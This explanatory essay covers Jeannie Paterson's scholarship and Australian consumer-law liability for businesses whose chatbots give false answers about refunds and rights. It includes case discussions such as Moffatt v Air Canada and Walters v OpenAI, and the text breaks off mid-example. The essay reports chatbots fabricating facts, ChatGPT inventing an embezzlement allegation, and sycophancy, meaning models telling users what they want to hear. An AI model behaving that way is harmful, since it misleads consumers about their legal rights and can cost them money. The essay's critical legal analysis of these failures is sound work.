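# Jeannie Paterson on AI chatbots, false answers and liability for misleading conduct

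## Paterson's work and the Australian law on misleading conduct

Jeannie Marie Paterson is an Australian legal scholar who studies consumer protection and artificial intelligence. A growing part of her work examines the legal consequences when a business's chatbot gives a customer a false answer about a price or a refund, or when a customer mistakes the chatbot for a person. The main Australian rule for such cases is the general ban on misleading conduct in the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer protection statute. The ban long predates these chatbots and applies to businesses whatever tools they use.

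Paterson is a professor at Melbourne Law School and co-founded the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), which she directs. Her background is in contract law as much as in technology. Melbourne Law School's *Professor Jeannie Paterson* lists her as co-author, with Andrew Robertson, of a widely used contract law textbook, and notes that the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, cited her work in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Jeannie Paterson* lists a doctorate from Monash University and 160 scholarly works. CAIDE deliberately combines disciplines, and the directors' note in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) opens with the start of a joke about a lawyer, a philosopher and a computer scientist.

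In 2024 the federal government appointed Paterson to its temporary AI expert group. She writes in a profile for Melbourne Law School that the group considered mandatory guardrails, which are safety duties that the law would impose on developers, the companies that build AI models, and on deployers, the businesses that put AI in front of customers. In the same profile, she describes her research subject as "misleading AI". This includes deepfake fraud, where Paterson sees a gap because no general duty of care requires the provider of an AI tool to prevent someone else's fraud. A retailer's chatbot at first looks like an easier problem, because an identifiable business chose to use it.

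A year later, in a *Court of Conscience* article (Issue 19, 2025), Paterson still counted voluntary standards as a key Australian response to the risks of AI. Where AI-specific rules are voluntary, a consumer misled by a chatbot must rely on general law.

### Sections 18 and 29

Section 18 of the ACL forbids conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. Parliament first enacted the ban in the Trade Practices Act in 1974 and carried it into the ACL in 2011. In *Truth Decay*, a 2024 speech, the Chief Justice of New South Wales called the statute "transformative" and noted that it covers trade and commerce generally as well as companies. Trade or commerce includes almost anything a business does to sell, but not a private sale between neighbours. Conduct includes more than speech, so a page layout can mislead, as can silence where a customer would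 expect a warning. "Likely" means there is a real rather than remote chance, so a court can find a breach before anyone has been misled.

A business's state of mind does not affect its liability for misleading conduct. In *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), a company acting as agent for the sale of a business was liable for passing on the seller's turnover figures, even though it did not know they were false. The High Court held that the company's managing director was not liable, because an accessory must know the facts that make the conduct a breach. Taking care is not a defence for the business itself either. Paterson (2025), in *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, gives two reasons why the law sometimes imposes such strict liability: the harm to the person misled and the incentive for the firm to take more care. A court therefore does not need to decide what a chatbot meant by its answer.

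Care does matter for predictions, because under section 4 of the ACL a statement about the future is misleading unless the business had reasonable grounds for it. The business has to put forward some evidence of those grounds. This rule covers a chatbot's promise of delivery by Friday, but not a misstatement of today's price.

Whether conduct misleads depends on its effect on the people it reaches. When a business addresses the public at large, the court imagines an ordinary, reasonable member of the audience and ignores extreme or fanciful reactions. The High Court applied this test in *Campomar v Nike* (2000), where pharmacies stocked a perfume called Nike Sport Fragrance near perfumes from other sports brands. An ordinary shopper could well have thought, wrongly, that the sportswear company was behind it. When a business deals with one known person, the court considers what that person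 knew and everything that passed between them. A chatbot conversation is one-to-one, so a court would probably examine it in this second way, although every visitor sees the same greeting and the same notices around the chat window.

Section 29 is narrower and bans specific false or misleading representations that a business makes when it supplies or promotes goods or services. A representation is a statement of fact, a promise or an impression, conveyed by words or conduct. The list covers price, quality and what a product does. It also covers the existence or effect of a customer's rights and remedies, which matters to any shop whose chatbot answers questions about returns. Those rights include consumer guarantees, which are promises about quality or care that the ACL adds to consumer sales and that a contract generally cannot remove. If a chatbot tells the owner of a broken kettle that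 the shop never refunds sale items, it has misstated those rights.

A breach of section 18 carries no fine, but a court can impose a civil penalty for a breach of section 29. In November 2022 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for a company to A$50 million or three times the benefit gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30 per cent of the company's turnover during the breach. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator that enforces the ACL, can bring a case under both sections at once.

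Anyone who suffers loss because of a breach of either section has six years to sue for damages. The claimant need not be a consumer, so a rival trader can sue too. The ACCC or anyone else can ask for an injunction, and a court can also order a refund or undo a contract. Damages usually put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the misleading statement, rather than the position they would have been in if it were true. Someone who buys a A$900 fridge because a chatbot gave the wrong width can recover the cost of that mistake, such as removal and the drop in value on resale, but not the price of a fridge that fits.

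Few people would go to court over a purchase as small as a fridge. Tan, Paterson and Webb (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims*, cite a national survey in which 31 per cent of consumers with a problem had not yet had it resolved. They also cite a Victorian survey in which only 51.5 per cent of respondents showed an accurate understanding of consumer law, the lowest result among five areas of law. Application fees and expert reports add to the cost of a formal claim. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the regulator, which can act for many customers at once but must first learn of the false answers.

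### Why chatbots give false answers

Generative AI composes new text, whereas older chatbots chose from prewritten answers. It can present a false statement as fact, an error known as a hallucination. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), in which the ACCC works with the media, privacy and online safety regulators, described the mechanism in 2023. The model turns a customer's question into numbers, passes them through the layers of a network, which apply weights learned in training on a vast body of text, and turns the result back into words. The output is a prediction of the words likely to follow. Some systems check it for offensive content, but nothing in this basic process compares it with the shop's returns policy. The model can also write a fluent answer when its training data contain none.

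Developers can reduce the problem through retrieval augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and works from them. Tan and colleagues accept that this may improve accuracy in legal uses, but find it unclear whether it can make up for how much less consumers know than the businesses they are in dispute with. They also doubt that consumers have the time or experience to check what a chatbot tells them. Checking may also be harder than with a search engine. DP-REG warned that a chatbot might give one authoritative-sounding answer without sources, whereas a search offers several websites to compare.

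The number of false answers customers receive depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly and on whether it guesses or declines when it cannot. For example, a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the rest gives 30 false answers, while one that also answers 70 correctly but declines the rest gives none.

A model's score on a general knowledge test is also a poor guide to how accurate a retailer's chatbot will be, because the chatbot may have access to the company's own documents and is asked a narrower range of questions.

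One false answer to one customer can be enough for liability under section 18, so the number of false answers hardly matters there. The number could affect the size of a penalty under section 29, because the court has to weigh the circumstances of the breach. A business that chose a model prone to guessing, for a job where guesses cost customers money, would find that choice harder to justify.

### Flexible law in need of adjustment

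Paterson and Maker (2024) argue in *Consumer protection law and AI* that consumer law can probably adapt to AI but needs recalibrating. Yvette Maker is a legal scholar at the University of Tasmania, and the chapter is in a Cambridge handbook on private law and AI. In the abstract, Paterson and Maker say that stronger responses are justified where a dealing involves significant risk and relevant consumer vulnerability, and that both are present in the current and predicted uses of AI that concern consumers.

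The wording of the statute supports the claim about flexibility. Section 18 does not mention any particular medium, and courts have applied the same ban to newspapers, television and websites. A statute written specifically for the chatbots of 2023 might already fail to cover the AI agents that now act on a customer's behalf. Paterson and Maker are still cautious, saying only that consumer law is "likely to be able to be sufficiently flexible".

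Recalibration is harder to define. Section 18 sets one standard for every seller. A chatbot for anxious teenagers and a chatbot that sells garden hoses are subject to the same test, though the court would consider a different audience for each. If risk and vulnerability justify a stronger response, that response probably has to include something besides section 18, perhaps duties that apply before a product is released or closer supervision by the regulator. A fair objection is that the ban has lasted half a century partly because nobody tailored it to particular products, and that each special rule brings an argument about which products it covers.

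The chapter came early in a run of work on chatbots. CAIDE's *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*, the centre's own list of its research in this field, and the University of Melbourne profile supply many of the titles. In date order, the main pieces besides the chapter are these:

- 2023: Paterson writes on AI that misleads consumers through the tools they shop with.
- May 2024: Paterson, in *Responsibility for Hallucinating*, a seminar paper, asks whether disclaimers protect the provider of a chatbot that gives wrong professional advice.
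- 2024: *Misleading or Deceptive AI* presents transparency as the baseline for responsible AI in sales to consumers.
- June 2025: Paterson turns to AI that imitates people or seems to understand their feelings.
- 2025: Tan and colleagues consider chatbots that would inform consumers about their own legal disputes.
- 2025: the article in Court of Conscience draws on consumer credit regulation to judge what AI literacy can achieve.
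- 2026: Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, take up a doctrine that courts have generally applied to influence between humans.
- 2026: *Liability and Limitation for AI Services*, a book chapter, covers contract, statute and voluntary standards in Australia.

Paterson's early work is about information, such as a shopping tool giving a customer a wrong idea of a product. Hallucination made that problem worse. By 2025 she was writing as much about what people believe a chatbot is as about the information it gives, and in 2026 about its power over their choices. She has remained confident in existing law throughout. CAIDE announced a lecture by Paterson for 7 May 2026 on contractual liability for AI agents. Its stated aim was to show that contract law can respond to the harm these agents cause in ways that are "doctrinally and normatively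 compelling".

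## When a false chatbot answer is misleading conduct, and who is responsible

An ordinary complaint is a good test of Paterson's confidence in existing law. Suppose a customer buys a vacuum cleaner on sale for A$600, and the motor burns out after four months. Under the ACL she can choose a refund, because no reasonable buyer who knew of the fault would have bought the machine. She describes the problem to the chatbot on the shop's website and asks for her money back, but it replies that no refund is due on sale items.

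### The refund example

Section 29 covers the reply because it is a representation about the customer's rights. The reply misleads even if it reports the shop's policy correctly, because a shop's policy cannot override the ACL. But what she typed matters, because the same reply would be true for a customer who had simply changed her mind. The ACL gives no right to a refund in that case. If she had asked only whether sale items can be returned, her complaint would be about what the chatbot left out, since someone who asks a shop about returns could well expect to be told that different rules apply to faulty goods.

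The shop is responsible for the reply, which appeared on its website under its name. A court need not treat the chatbot as an employee or agent to reach that result. Some groups that contributed to the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) worried about the rules that attribute the conduct and knowledge of directors, employees and agents to a company, because an AI system is none of these. This could matter when a claim depends on what the company knew, but a claim under section 18 does not.

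In a case like this, there is rarely any dispute that the shop was acting in trade or commerce, because dealing with complaints about goods is part of selling them. The reply was also likely to mislead the customer, because she probably knew little about her rights and the answer came from the business that ought to know them. A link to an accurate returns page would help the shop's case, but perhaps not much if the reply gave her no reason to open it.

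Loss is harder to establish. The false answer does not end her right to a refund, so if she learns the truth a week later and the shop refunds her, she has lost little except time. If she gives up for good, she has lost A$600. She cannot add the price of a replacement, because she would have needed one anyway. Delay can also make the loss permanent, since the right to reject faulty goods lapses after a reasonable period. She must also show that the reply caused the loss, and she could not do that if she had never meant to pursue the refund. The ACCC can seek a penalty without proving that anyone lost money.

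### The business that runs the chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. Air Canada refused to pay. The chatbot's answer had linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

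Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but never explained why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. He said the chatbot was just part of the website, and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

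The ruling is well known, but it is a small claims decision and does not bind other courts, including Australian ones. In a message to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. It is also unclear whether the case involved generative AI. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The false answer may have been an outdated sentence that an employee had typed in.

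Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and resulting damage. An Australian customer who sued under section 18 of the ACL would not have to prove the duty or the carelessness. Rivers easily found carelessness, but a retailer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim and still be liable under section 18.

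Generative AI widens the range of errors a shop may have to answer for. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026) reported that most Australian retailers still used simple chatbots that steer customers through menus, but that Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings had begun to introduce generative ones built on models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. A menu for tracking orders cannot give electrical advice, but a customer might ask a hardware store's generative chatbot how to replace a power point. Technically correct instructions could still mislead if they omit that Australian law generally reserves such work for licensed electricians, and the customer might then suffer an injury rather than lose a refund.

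New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position as the Canadian tribunal in guidance on AI published on 18 November 2026. The Commission enforces the Fair Trading Act, which also bans misleading conduct. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a business can be responsible if its chatbot promises a refund policy that the business does not offer, even if it bought the tool from someone else. "Using AI does not shift that accountability and responsibility," said the Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan. The Commission advises businesses to test their chatbots regularly and keep records that support their claims, and warns them not to treat AI output as evidence that a claim is true. The maximum penalty under the Act is NZ$600,000 for each breach by a business, far below Australia's A$50 million. The guidance shows how the regulator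 will approach a case, but it creates no new law and does not settle how a court would decide.

### The company that built the model

If the customer puts her question to ChatGPT instead of the shop, OpenAI is the only business involved. Whether OpenAI makes a representation of its own depends partly on *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), a High Court of Australia decision about search advertising. Between 2005 and 2008, Google displayed paid links beside its ordinary search results. Advertisers could choose a competitor's name as a keyword, so a search for the travel agency Harvey World Travel could bring up an advertisement for STA Travel. By the time the case reached the High Court, nobody disputed that the advertisements at issue were misleading, but the parties disagreed about whether Google had misled anyone by showing them.

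An appeal court had held that Google had engaged in misleading conduct, reasoning that each advertiser's link was Google's response to the user's search. The High Court unanimously reversed that decision because Google had not created the links and ordinary users would have understood that the claims were the advertisers' own. When a business passes on another's statement, the court asked whether a reasonable member of the audience would think the business had adopted or endorsed it. It compared Google with a newspaper that prints an advertisement.

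Paterson commented on the decision that year with Sarah Mulcahy, then a law student. They wrote that "the pivotal issue here was control", and that Google had little control over what its algorithm displayed. They warned that a website operator might be liable if it had more control, or if it left a comment online after learning that it was misleading. On the second point, a shop that keeps its chatbot running after customers report false refund answers would have a weak defence. But the commentary predates ChatGPT by nine years and does not discuss systems that write their own answers.

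The High Court's reasoning fits such systems poorly. When ChatGPT composes an answer about a shop's refunds, the answer is the system's own response to the user, which is how the appeal court had wrongly described Google's links. OpenAI is not passing on an advertiser's claim. It also trains the model and decides how it should behave, although it does not choose each sentence. The comparison with Google is closer when ChatGPT quotes the shop's returns page and links to it, because the user can then see who made the claim.

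OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT is a tool, and that a reasonable user does not take each answer as a statement by the company. That argument is persuasive when a user asks for a short story or help with a draft. It is less persuasive when a company promotes its product as a source of answers and a user asks a plain factual question. For those answers, the argument that OpenAI is making a representation seems stronger than the tool argument, but *Google v ACCC* does not settle the issue.

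A German court has already rejected a similar defence. In *You can't blame the AI*, the technology consultant Carl Heaton (2026) describes a ruling of 9 June 2026 in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made those connections. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements". The case was decided under German law, and the claimants were publishers whose reputations had suffered, not consumers who had lost money. Still, it shows a court separating text that Google composes from material it merely displays.

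When a shop's chatbot runs on another company's model, the developer is further removed from the customer. The customer sees the shop's name, may never learn whose model it is, and would take the answer as the shop's. A developer such as OpenAI is also unlikely to be liable as an accessory, because it would not know that her vacuum cleaner had failed. *Google v ACCC* does not help the shop, because a reasonable customer would not think the shop was passing on a software company's opinion about the shop's own refunds.

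### Detecting and proving a breach

In 2023 Paterson examined shopping tools such as recommender systems, comparison sites, voice assistants and chatbots. Businesses promote these tools as a way to handle more information than anyone could read, but they can mislead consumers about what the tools are, what they can do and how well they do it. In the paper's abstract, Paterson argues that broad bans on misleading conduct can in principle deal with this. In practice, a breach may be hard to prove because the tools are opaque, adapt over time, operate at scale and personalise their results. Paterson therefore considers whether the transparency and explanations that responsible AI frameworks call for could supplement consumer law, and what regulators would have to do to make them effective.

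*ACCC v Trivago* shows the problem in a system simpler than today's chatbots. Trivago, a hotel price comparison website, advertised itself as a way to find the best deal. But its ranking algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid for each click, and Trivago's own data showed that a more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one in about two-thirds of listings. The Federal Court heard expert evidence on how the algorithm worked and found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers. In 2022 it ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. Existing law was enough to hold Trivago liable, but only after a regulator had gathered evidence that no customer could have obtained alone.

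A false answer about a refund is easier to prove than a misleading recommendation, because the customer has to show what the chatbot wrote, not why the model wrote it. Recommendations are closer to *Trivago*. Some respondents told the Treasury that courts can find misleading conduct more easily in a factual error than in an omission or a subtle influence on a consumer's judgement. In the Treasury's example, a shop's chatbot that recommends appliances from the shop's range need not mention that a competitor charges less, but the shop may be liable if it lets customers believe that the chatbot compares prices across all businesses.

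Proving that a chatbot gave one false answer does not show how many others it gave. A regulator can read a static returns page once and know what every visitor saw, but a generative chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a shop's chatbot gets one refund question in 200 wrong. An investigator who asks once has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the error. If each answer is independent, the investigator would need to ask about 600 times to have a 95 per cent chance. With 100,000 refund conversations a year, the chatbot would give 500 wrong answers. This supports Paterson's concern about scale, even where a single breach is easy to prove.

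Chatbots can also make evidence easier to find. *Chatbots on the front line*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, notes that customer service has always been risky under the ACL, partly because businesses struggle to record and monitor what staff say to customers. A chatbot can store every conversation. If the business has to keep those records and the regulator can search them, 500 wrong answers are easier to find than 500 wrong phone calls. This kind of transparency to a regulator would probably help the vacuum cleaner's owner more than a public explanation of how the model works.

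The Treasury was less concerned than Paterson about the difficulty of proving a breach. It accepted that opaque AI systems can leave consumers without enough evidence, but noted that other complex products do too. It considered a proposed EU directive, since withdrawn, under which courts would in some cases have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's failure. The Treasury found insufficient evidence that Australia needed such a rule, and saw no need to give the ACCC new powers specific to AI. Neither conclusion really answers Paterson's point that breaches may go unnoticed. A presumption about causation helps only customers who already know that something went wrong.

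### Whether developers should bear more of the risk

On liability, the Treasury largely agreed with Paterson that existing law is flexible enough. Some groups had told it that strict liability was hard on businesses, especially small ones, because AI systems are prone to hallucinate. The Treasury replied that hallucination was no reason to re-examine the ban on misleading conduct, and that businesses must make sure their technology is fit for purpose. It conceded that small businesses may find this difficult.

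The Treasury said a small business can pass the cost of its liability back to its chatbot supplier. In its example, a business pays A$1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot, which then misleads customers. The business is liable to them, but because the subscription costs less than A$100,000, the consumer guarantees generally protect the business as a buyer too. It can seek a remedy from the supplier if the malfunction breached the guarantee that the service would be fit for purpose.

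That protection has a gap, because the shop can be liable for a single false answer, while its claim against the supplier depends on whether the service as a whole met the required standard. A chatbot that answers 199 out of 200 refund questions correctly might well be fit for purpose. The shop would then bear the whole cost of the one false answer, although the developer may be better placed to make the model more accurate. Corrs, another Australian law firm, advises in *AI washing and cyber washing* that technology-neutral laws will typically apply to the businesses that use AI, while developers can exclude liability by contract. This is too broad if Corrs means that a contract can always remove the guarantees, but many small shops will lack the money to challenge such a term in court.

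There are still good reasons to start with the shop. It chose to use a chatbot, it benefits from the savings, and it can limit the topics the chatbot covers or send refund requests to staff. The customer also needs someone she can identify and sue. The Treasury compared AI with a caravan, which one company may assemble from many others' parts, and said the ACL should largely shield consumers from such complexity. Even if developers had to share the final cost, the customer would not need to pursue them.

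The consumer group CHOICE has called for a general safety duty that covers everyone in the AI supply chain, with a full range of penalties and remedies, and for more resources for the ACCC. Such a duty might cover dangerous electrical advice, but it would probably not help with a wrongly refused refund. Australia's Digital Duty of Care has the same limit, because it targets serious harm and a loss of A$600 is unlikely to qualify. *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), from the news site Called It, describes a duty on chatbot providers to curb such harm, a right for users to sue, and fines of up to 5 per cent of revenue or A$109.2 million.

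English law approaches responsibility differently. Mary Young explains in *New Law Journal* that a claim for misrepresentation needs a false statement by the other party or its agent, and that autonomous systems do not fit easily with either idea. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on AI harms in January 2026. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* records that the taskforce published its final statement on private claims in July. In negligence, a claimant has to show that someone was careless, for example in designing the system or in deploying it without enough testing. A developer can be directly liable in negligence if it owed the claimant a duty of care. But the vacuum cleaner's owner would have to find out how the chatbot was built and tested, which she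 does not have to do under section 18.

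## Whether disclaimers protect a business from its chatbot's errors

A business can put a warning under the chat window that its chatbot's answers may be wrong. In "Responsibility for Hallucinating", her May 2024 seminar paper on chatbots that give medical, legal or dispute-resolution advice, Paterson considers whether such a warning protects the business. She examines a general assumption that contract, tort and consumer law will regulate these services well enough, and notes that the result for a client could be catastrophic if a chatbot invents a critical fact. Only the abstract is public, and it does not include her answer.

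Whether a disclaimer protects a business depends largely on what the business wants it to achieve. A notice might correct a false impression before it misleads anyone. A contract term might exclude liability to a customer whom the chatbot did mislead. A warning might persuade customers to check an answer before they act on it. Businesses often use one sentence for all three purposes, although it may work for one and fail for the others.

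### Correcting the false impression

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty Pty Limited* (2004) gives the most support to a business that relies on small print. In 1997 Jeffrey Butcher and Judith Radford agreed to pay A$1.36 million for a waterfront house north of Sydney. The estate agent's brochure reproduced a survey diagram that placed the high water mark beyond the swimming pool, which the couple planned to move. They later came to believe that the boundary ran through the pool, and a government department told them they could not move it as they wished. The brochure carried a statement in small type on both sides that the information came from sources believed to be reliable, that its accuracy was not guaranteed, and that readers should make their own enquiries.

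The majority held that the agent had not misled the buyers, because it had only passed on the vendor's information. Butcher never noticed the disclaimers, but the majority thought reasonable buyers would have read such a short document in full before using it to brief a designer and a builder. Australian Contract Law's *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* lists two of the five judges as dissenting.

The disclaimers were only part of the reasoning. The buyers were shrewd and had professional advisers, the diagram was plainly a surveyor's work, and nobody expects a suburban estate agent to survey land. The majority added that a different test might suit "plaintiffs of limited experience acting without professional advice in rushed circumstances". Someone asking a shop's chatbot about a broken vacuum cleaner is much closer to that description. The shop also can't attribute the answer to an outside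 source, because its own chatbot composed it. In *Butcher* the vendor, whose information it was, had to repay a A$200,000 deposit with interest. REINSW's *Don't shoot the messenger*, written for estate agents in New South Wales, says it is a common mistake to believe that a disclaimer is enough to remove liability.

Small print did not protect TPG in the High Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v TPG Internet Pty Ltd* (2013). TPG advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month. It disclosed much less prominently that customers also had to rent a home phone line for another A$30 a month, for at least six months, and pay a setup fee and a deposit, which brought the minimum cost to A$509.89. The majority held that the advertisements were misleading and restored a A$2 million penalty, which an appeal court had cut to A$50,000. The majority reasoned that TPG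 had chosen which words to emphasise and that many people would absorb only the general thrust. Customers would learn the full terms before they signed up, but that was no defence, because a business can breach the ban on misleading conduct by drawing people into negotiations with a false impression.

*TPG* helps the vacuum cleaner's owner, though a shop could point out that the court stressed that TPG's advertisements interrupted people who had not asked for them, whereas someone who types a question will probably read the reply carefully. The trial judge even accepted that the small print about the phone line in a TPG brochure was good enough, because people read brochures more closely. But that small print contained the correct information, while a notice that answers may contain errors does not mention that the owner can have her A$600 back. After reading both the reply and the notice,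 she still has a definite statement that no refund is due and no specific information to contradict it.

A more precise notice would be more likely to protect the shop. Beside every reply about returns, the shop could state that the chatbot cannot assess faulty goods and that the law may entitle the customer to a refund even on a sale item. That might keep customers from being misled, provided the chatbot did not then contradict it. Lander & Rogers advises businesses to disclose a chatbot's limits clearly, but also to install safeguards against wrong answers about refunds and to monitor conversations. Inside Retail told retailers in March 2026 that they are responsible for what their chatbots say even when the system "goes rogue".

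### Excluding liability

A notice in a chat window may not be a contract term, because a customer who asks a question has not necessarily agreed to anything. By contrast, people must accept the terms of general-purpose services such as ChatGPT and Gemini before using them, as *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Even a term the customer has accepted cannot remove liability for misleading conduct. In *Henjo Investments v Collins Marrickville* (1988), the seller of a restaurant pointed to a clause in which the buyer agreed that it was not relying on anything the seller had told it. The Full Federal Court held the seller liable anyway because a private contract cannot override a statute that protects the public. Such a clause can still be evidence that the buyer relied on something else.

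Someone who pays for an advice chatbot is also protected by the consumer guarantees. Under section 60 of the ACL, a business that supplies services to a consumer guarantees that it will use due care and skill. Section 64 voids any term that excludes, restricts or modifies that guarantee, or the business's liability for breaching it. A term that the provider "accepts no liability for errors" therefore has no effect on an ordinary consumer's claim under section 60.

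The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it requires care, not correct answers. A provider that had tested its chatbot and corrected known faults might meet it even if one answer was badly wrong. The customer would then have to rely on section 18.

There is also an exception for services that people do not ordinarily buy for personal or household use. The supplier can limit its liability to supplying the service again or paying for someone else to do so, unless relying on that limit would be unfair or unreasonable. Customer-service chatbots are not ordinarily bought for personal or household use, so if a shop wants its chatbot supplier to share the cost of a false answer, the supplier may be able to cap what it owes at little more than the subscription fee.

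The rules on unfair contract terms apply to standard-form contracts with consumers and small businesses. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, would cause detriment to the customer, and goes beyond what the business reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest. Unfair terms are void, and since November 2023 courts have also been able to penalise businesses for using them. Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, of the law firm Wotton Kearney, observe that AI vendors often try to place the risk on the user through their standard terms, and that the enforceability of such clauses is untested. They suggest these clauses may encourage customers to use AI responsibly. The argument is reasonable for a company that can test the product before deploying it, but weak for someone asking a single question about a refund.

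A disclaimer can also create liability. A provider that tells consumers they have no remedy for a chatbot's errors may be misstating their rights, in breach of section 29.

Singapore's law leaves more room for argument. Its Unfair Contract Terms Act allows a business to exclude liability for some losses caused by negligence if the term is reasonable. In the Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), the lawyers P Sivakumar and Dillion Chua doubt that a standard AI disclaimer would count as reasonable, because a Singapore court had called a lawyer negligent for filing fake citations without checking them. That case is weak support, since a lawyer's duty is very different from a retailer's. They are more persuasive when they argue that a business cannot let a chatbot speak for it and then refuse to honour the chatbot's promises.

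Disclaimers have worked best against negligence claims. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an English bank gave a reference for a company's finances "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that those words prevented the bank from owing a duty of care. A chatbot provider could try the same argument. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, English courts have not yet settled how far a duty extends when a chatbot gives information or advice without human involvement. In Australia, the disclaimer argument would defeat only the negligence claim if it succeeded, and the provider could still be liable under sections 18 and 60.

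### Telling customers to check

Following a general warning to check a chatbot's answers can take customers a lot of time. The chatbot in the earlier example gets one refund question in 200 wrong. If checking an answer takes 15 minutes, 200 customers who follow the warning will need 50 hours in total to catch one error. Customers who have checked a few answers and found them correct have good reason to stop. A warning may therefore lose its effect as a chatbot becomes more accurate, and the remaining errors will reach people who no longer check.

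Tan and colleagues stress that many customers could not properly check a chatbot's answers even if they tried. They also cite research in which earlier models often accepted a user's mistaken legal assumptions. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that sale items are never refundable may be told that this is correct.

Lim and Paterson (2025), in *The law relies on being precise. AI is disrupting that*, call this tendency sycophancy, meaning that the system gives the answer the user seems to want. Their main example is an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who had to decide whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing a trampoline. Newsom found three very different answers in three dictionaries, then asked ChatGPT. He concluded that such models are "one tool among many", to be tested against dictionaries, history and common sense. The vacuum cleaner's owner has no comparable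 tools, which is probably why she asked the chatbot.

Even people who know how to check AI output may not do it. Tan and colleagues report that the Victorian legal regulator barred a solicitor from practising as a principal, and required two years of supervised work, after the solicitor submitted AI-invented case citations to a court. The solicitor had legal training and a professional duty to be accurate. The law firm CMS similarly notes in *LLM let you down* that users of AI tools in general seem to ignore or misunderstand express warnings about mistakes.

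Customers can check a chatbot's answer more easily if it links to the exact passage that supports it. Sivakumar and Chua recommend such links and also want businesses to send high-risk questions to staff. But a link doesn't guarantee that the business will avoid liability. Air Canada lost to Jake Moffatt even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Warnings did help the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a false allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Riehl worked out within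 90 minutes that this was untrue, but Walters still sued. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip and argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid liability.

The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, which Goldman (2025) sets out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things and had received repeated warnings, so a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it. Second, OpenAI was not at fault, partly because it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. Third, Walters had admitted to suffering no actual damage.

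A claim by Riehl under section 18 would probably have failed as well, because an Australian court would consider what Riehl already knew. ChatGPT misled the journalist only briefly, if at all. Repeated warnings can therefore give a business considerable protection against a claim by an experienced user. They give less protection when a customer has never seen a chatbot invent an answer and has no reason to suspect this one.

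The finding on fault is less useful to an Australian business. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court rejected this because it would amount to strict liability, which section 18 does impose. Goldman thinks the claim was too weak for the case to offer much guidance, but adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation liability, there is little point in bringing such cases. Tedone doubts that the reasoning on warnings will last, because as people come to trust AI in their daily work, courts may find it harder to hold that a reasonable user does not believe it.

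### A chatbot sold as legal help

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner pays A$20 a month for a chatbot advertised with the words "Know your consumer rights in minutes". It wrongly tells her that she must accept a repair, when she can choose a refund. The provider states in its terms that the service gives general information only and that users should not rely on it.

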